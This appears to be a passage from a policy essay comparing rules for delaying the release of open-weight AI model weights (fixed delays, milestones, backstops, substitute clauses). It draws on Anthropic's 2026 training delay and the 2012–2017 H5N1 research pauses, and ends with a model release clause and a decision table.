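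The fourth option, a substitute clause, ends the wait when someone else publishes comparable weights. It can accompany any of the other rules.

### The rules on the same numbers

Commey does not compare these rules, but the formula for the chance that defenders deploy protection first extends easily to them. The results below are new calculations using Commey's illustrative rates, not findings from a study. Defenders again deploy at a rate m of 2.5 a year, and attackers find substitutes at a rate s of 0.95 a year. If the public waits a fixed 12 months for the weights, defenders have a 70% chance of deploying protection first.

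Suppose the developer adds a milestone and keeps the year as a backstop. The chance is still 70%, because the defenders still have to finish within the year and before the attackers. But the developer now publishes as soon as they finish. With a backstop of B years, the average wait is

(1 − e^(−mB))/m

For one year, this is (1 − 0.082)/2.5 = 0.367 years, or 4.4 months. A fixed one-year delay therefore keeps the model closed 7.6 months longer on average without improving the defenders' chance.

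A pure milestone has no backstop, so the chance rises to m/(m + s), or 72%, and the average wait rises to 1/m, or 4.8 months. The backstop makes little difference here because defenders miss the backstop date in only 8% of cases. In most of those cases, sophisticated attackers already have a substitute, so publishing on that date gives them something new in only about 3% of all cases. Low-skill attackers, who rarely find substitutes, could gain in all 8%.

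A backstop matters much more when defenders are slow. If they take two years on average (m = 0.5), a pure milestone gives them a 34% chance and an average wait of 24 months. A one-year backstop reduces the chance to 26% and the wait to 9.4 months. In 61% of cases, the developer releases the model before the defenses are finished. A developer should estimate how often a backstop would take effect before setting one.

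### What false certificates do

Suppose the certifier sometimes approves a milestone that defenders have not met, and that these false certificates arrive at a rate f of 2.5 a year. Defenders finish at the same rate, so half of the releases under a pure milestone would follow a false certificate. To succeed, defenders now have to finish before both the attackers and the false certificate:

m/(m + s + f) = 2.5/5.95 = 0.42

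The pure milestone falls from 72% to 42%, well below the 60% for a fixed six-month delay. A one-year backstop doesn't help, because the false certificate usually comes much earlier. Even with a far better certifier, with a false-certificate rate of 0.75 a year, about 23% of releases would follow a false certificate, and the pure milestone would do no better than the fixed six-month delay.

A six-month minimum wait repairs most of the damage. No certificate can release the weights during that time, so defenders have the same 59.5% chance as under the fixed delay. There is also a chance of e^(−5.95 × 0.5), or 5.1%, that by month six the defenders have not finished, the attackers have no substitute and no false certificate exists. The race then continues, and defenders win it 42% of the time. The total is

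0.595 + 0.051 × 0.420 = 0.617

or about 62%. This assumes that a false certificate from the second month still counts in the sixth. If the certifier repeats the tests at the end of the minimum wait and catches the earlier mistake, the last step applies in 17.8% of cases instead of 5.1%, and the total rises to 67%.

With a certifier this poor, the date provides nearly all the protection. The milestone adds 2 percentage points to the protection from a fixed six-month wait, or 7 if the certifier repeats the tests. With a reliable certifier, the minimum wait adds no protection in this calculation and lengthens the average wait from 4.8 to 7.4 months. The extra 2.6 months are a safeguard in case the certificate is wrong.

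The table compares the rules. For the rule with a review, the last two columns assume that the reviewer passes unfinished defenses half the time.

| Rule | Defenders first, reliable certifier | Average wait | Defenders first, unreliable certifier | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed six months | 60% | 6.0 months | 60% | 6.0 months |
| Fixed year | 70% | 12.0 months | 70% | 12.0 months |
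| Pure milestone | 72% | 4.8 months | 42% | 2.4 months |
| Milestone, with a one-year backstop | 70% | 4.4 months | 42% | 2.4 months |
| Milestone, with a six-month minimum wait | 72% | 7.4 months | 62% | 6.2 months |
| Milestone, with both | 70% | 7.0 months | 62% | 6.2 months |
| Six months, extended once by six if defenses are unfinished | 70% | 7.7 months | 65% | 6.9 months |

The last rule works well because the reviewer's mistakes can affect only the second six months. It is less attractive if the reviewer tends to postpone releases that are ready rather than approve ones that are not.

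### What the comparison assumes

The most important assumption is that the rule does not change how fast defenders work. If a firm date made them 40% faster, as Project Zero saw at one vendor over several years, the fixed year would give them a 78% chance, higher than anything in the table. A pure milestone might slow them down, since they face no penalty for being late. If their average time rose from 4.8 months to 8.6, the pure milestone would give them a 60% chance, the same as a fixed six months at the original speed. Changes of this size would reorder the table, and nobody has measured how defenders respond to any of these rules.

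False certificates are also unlikely to occur at a steady rate. A developer may press for a certificate just after a competitor's launch or before it needs to raise money. A minimum wait helps only if that happens before the wait ends.

The calculation gives no value to time after the defenders finish. It therefore undervalues long delays, because a real defense reaches more people over time and defenders find mistakes in it.

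Finally, Commey assumes that a laboratory can commit to the timing it announces. In practice, people extend dates and reinterpret conditions, and both have happened recently.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training a closed model and review its progress before starting. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

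Readers could easily have misunderstood what Anthropic had postponed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release. A written rule should state both the date and the step it delays.

Outsiders will struggle to judge the January review. Journalists have not reported that Anthropic has a pass mark, a last possible date or an outside reviewer with the power to decide. According to Johnson, groups including METR and SecureBio now have "employee-like access" to the company's models, so they might be able to tell whether the security work was finished, but no role for them in the decision has been reported.

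Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that when Anthropic delayed the release, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff is a good way to use a delay, but an open-weight developer can copy it only in part, because much of the defensive work falls to hospitals, software maintainers and DNA companies.

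A six-week delay may also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this research would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Amodei still called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A delay that is substantial for a developer can still be too short for the people who install patches. If a developer held back open weights for six weeks, defenders would have only a 24% chance of finishing first at the illustrative rates.

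In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which is a milestone without a date. He said it would also try a 14-day minimum wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on more capable ones. For legislation, he suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Amodei also discussed how governments could slow AI development. They could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training or deployment of more capable models until safeguards improve. Amodei prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. That reasoning is strongest when the company that wants to proceed also does the safety work. It is weaker when a developer's release depends on a DNA supplier's screening, because the developer doesn't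 do the screening.

### Sixty days that lasted a year

In 2012, influenza researchers began a fixed delay that later came to depend on a milestone. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The virus rarely infected humans but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and critics feared that an altered version might escape and start a pandemic. On January 20, 2012, 39 researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals.

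The date governed the pause for less than a month. In mid-February, a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for the work. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka later explained in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that the researchers had agreed. The meeting called the matter urgent, but the new condition had no deadline and did not specify how many countries had to act.

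By October, Fouchier and colleagues argued that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. They thought it unreasonable to wait for every country, but said researchers should not restart where the authorities had yet to decide. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over after 369 days, about six times its announced length.

CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) lists the Netherlands and China among the countries the researchers considered ready. Japan and the United States were still reviewing their policies. The American review mattered most because the US government had funded the original experiments. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch laboratory, told NPR that it might take up to three more years and asked, "how long do you want us to wait?" (WFDD, 2013). The US framework came out 29 days after the pause ended, on February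 21.

With a backstop date, Fouchier would have had an answer to his question from the start. A single short extension with a final date might also have given American officials enough time to issue their rules. But Fouchier could not have known that, because the head of the responsible American institute expected the guidance within weeks but had no exact timetable, and the officials reviewing the virus's security status had no target date.

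The people who declared the aims met also wanted to resume the work. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that an independent assessment was missing, but credited the pause with better explanations of safety measures and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Biosecurity of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, wanted the pause to continue. He asked whether people should worry if 10 or 100 more laboratories took up the work, a question the pause had not settled.

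The influenza researchers could restart in one country while those in another waited, as the American laboratory did while its funder finished the rules. But a developer that publishes model weights in one country publishes them everywhere, so a condition that covers several countries has to state in advance which of them must be ready.

The pause also did not cover publication, the step that was hardest to undo. *Nature* and *Science* published the two original studies in May and June 2012, while new experiments were still on hold. Governments could have stopped the experiments again later but could not have withdrawn the published methods.

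### Three years without a date

The US government tied its own pause to a milestone alone. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause would last until a broad review led to a new government policy, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

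The review included two public symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016, and recommendations from an advisory board in May. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but the pause continued for each department until it adopted its own review process. The health department did so in December 2017, about 38 months after the pause began. No other department issued an equivalent policy, so the pause stayed in force for the others.

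Some of that time was well spent, because the 2016 analysis provided the kind of formal assessment that critics said was missing when the voluntary pause ended. A condition can make people finish work they could skip under a fixed date. But without a backstop date, nothing forced a decision when each stage took longer.

The government also wrote a narrow exception that let an agency head fund research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". As Epstein points out, the word "urgently" ruled out research that was necessary but could wait. An exception for emergency defensive work in a model release could use the same test.

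The milestone's weakness was that it required a policy to exist but not to catch most of the relevant research. In the seven years after the health department adopted its process, reviewers considered only four proposals. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Unless the gap arose because some respondents misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution, the process was missing most of the research it was meant to cover. A developer that waits for "a screening law" or "an approved safety plan" runs the same risk.

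### When a rival publishes first

Unlike the influenza researchers, an open-weight developer has to worry that a competitor will suddenly make its pause pointless. A substitute clause addresses this risk.

In the calculation above, a clause that ends the wait when attackers obtain a substitute shortens the wait without changing the defenders' chance of finishing first, because by then they have either done so or failed to. If every substitute were a public release, the average wait would fall from 12 months to 7.7 under a fixed one-year delay, and from 4.4 months to 3.4 under a milestone with a one-year backstop. If only half of the substitutes were public, the average wait under the fixed delay would be 9.6 months. The clause therefore shortens a long fixed delay much more than the wait for a milestone that defenders usually meet quickly.

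The developer should define a substitute narrowly. A stolen copy held by one criminal group should not trigger the clause, because it does not help low-skill attackers. A hosted model should not trigger it either, because the provider can still ban users. The substitute's published weights should match the delayed model on the test that justified the delay and cost about the same to run. Kimi K3, for example, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but needed far more hardware than many attackers have.

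A loose definition of "substitute" could also let two developers use each other's models to justify their own releases. The first publishes a model slightly weaker than the one the second is waiting to release. The second calls it a substitute and publishes, and the first then uses that release to justify publishing its next version. Requiring a substitute to fully match the waiting model on a fixed test slows this down. A developer's own smaller models should not count as substitutes.

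### A model clause

The clause below combines all four elements. Its six-month minimum wait and twelve-month limit match the calculation, but a developer should replace them with figures based on its own defenders and rivals.

> 1. The wait begins when at least 90% of the named defenders have working access to the model. The developer will publish the start date within one week.
> 2. The developer will not publish the weights during the first six months, unless condition 6 applies.
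> 3. After that, the developer will publish the weights within one week of the certifier confirming that the milestone holds. The confirmation must rest on tests from the previous 30 days.
> 4. If the milestone is still unmet after twelve months, the developer will publish the weights unless the certifier finds that doing so would create a serious risk of mass casualties. The certifier will publish its finding, without details that would help an attacker.
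> 5. If the certifier makes that finding, the developer will extend the wait by three months and state what has to change. It may extend the wait at most twice. If the certifier still finds the same risk after the second extension, the developer will announce that the weights will stay closed under this policy. Otherwise, it will publish them.
> 6. The developer may publish at any time after another organization publishes weights that match this model on the tests that justified the wait, at no more than twice the running cost. An outside tester must confirm both the match and the cost. Hosted models, stolen copies and the developer's own models do not count.
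> 7. The developer will not change these terms during the wait, except to correct an error that the certifier has publicly confirmed.

Condition 5 can result in the model staying closed. That may disappoint people who planned around an open one, but they would know the outcome, which they wouldn't if the date were extended endlessly.

### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on whether the defense is measurable, whether the certifier is trusted, and whether rivals are fast. A defense is measurable if an outsider can establish its coverage within a few weeks from records the developer does not control. A certifier is trusted if it has little to gain from either finding and the developer cannot overrule it. Rivals are fast if someone will probably publish comparable weights before defenders can finish their work.

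If release could contribute to a catastrophe, any date in the table should trigger a published decision, as in condition 4 above, rather than an automatic release. The same should apply to a substitute clause, because a second model may be cheaper to run or easier to modify than the first.

| Measurable defense | Trusted certifier | Fast rivals | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Milestone with a late backstop, which defenders should rarely need |
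| Yes | Yes | Yes | Milestone with a backstop near the date when comparable weights are likely, and a substitute clause |
| Yes | No | No | Milestone with a minimum wait, new tests at the end of that wait, and a backstop |
| Yes | No | Yes | Short fixed delay with a substitute clause; publish coverage, but do not let it move the date |
| No | Yes | No | Date with a review, a limited number of extensions and a final date |
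| No | Yes | Yes | Short date with one brief extension and a substitute clause |
| No | No | No | Fixed delay, long enough for defenders' usual repair times |
| No | No | Yes | Very short fixed delay or none, with the effort going into helping defenders work faster |
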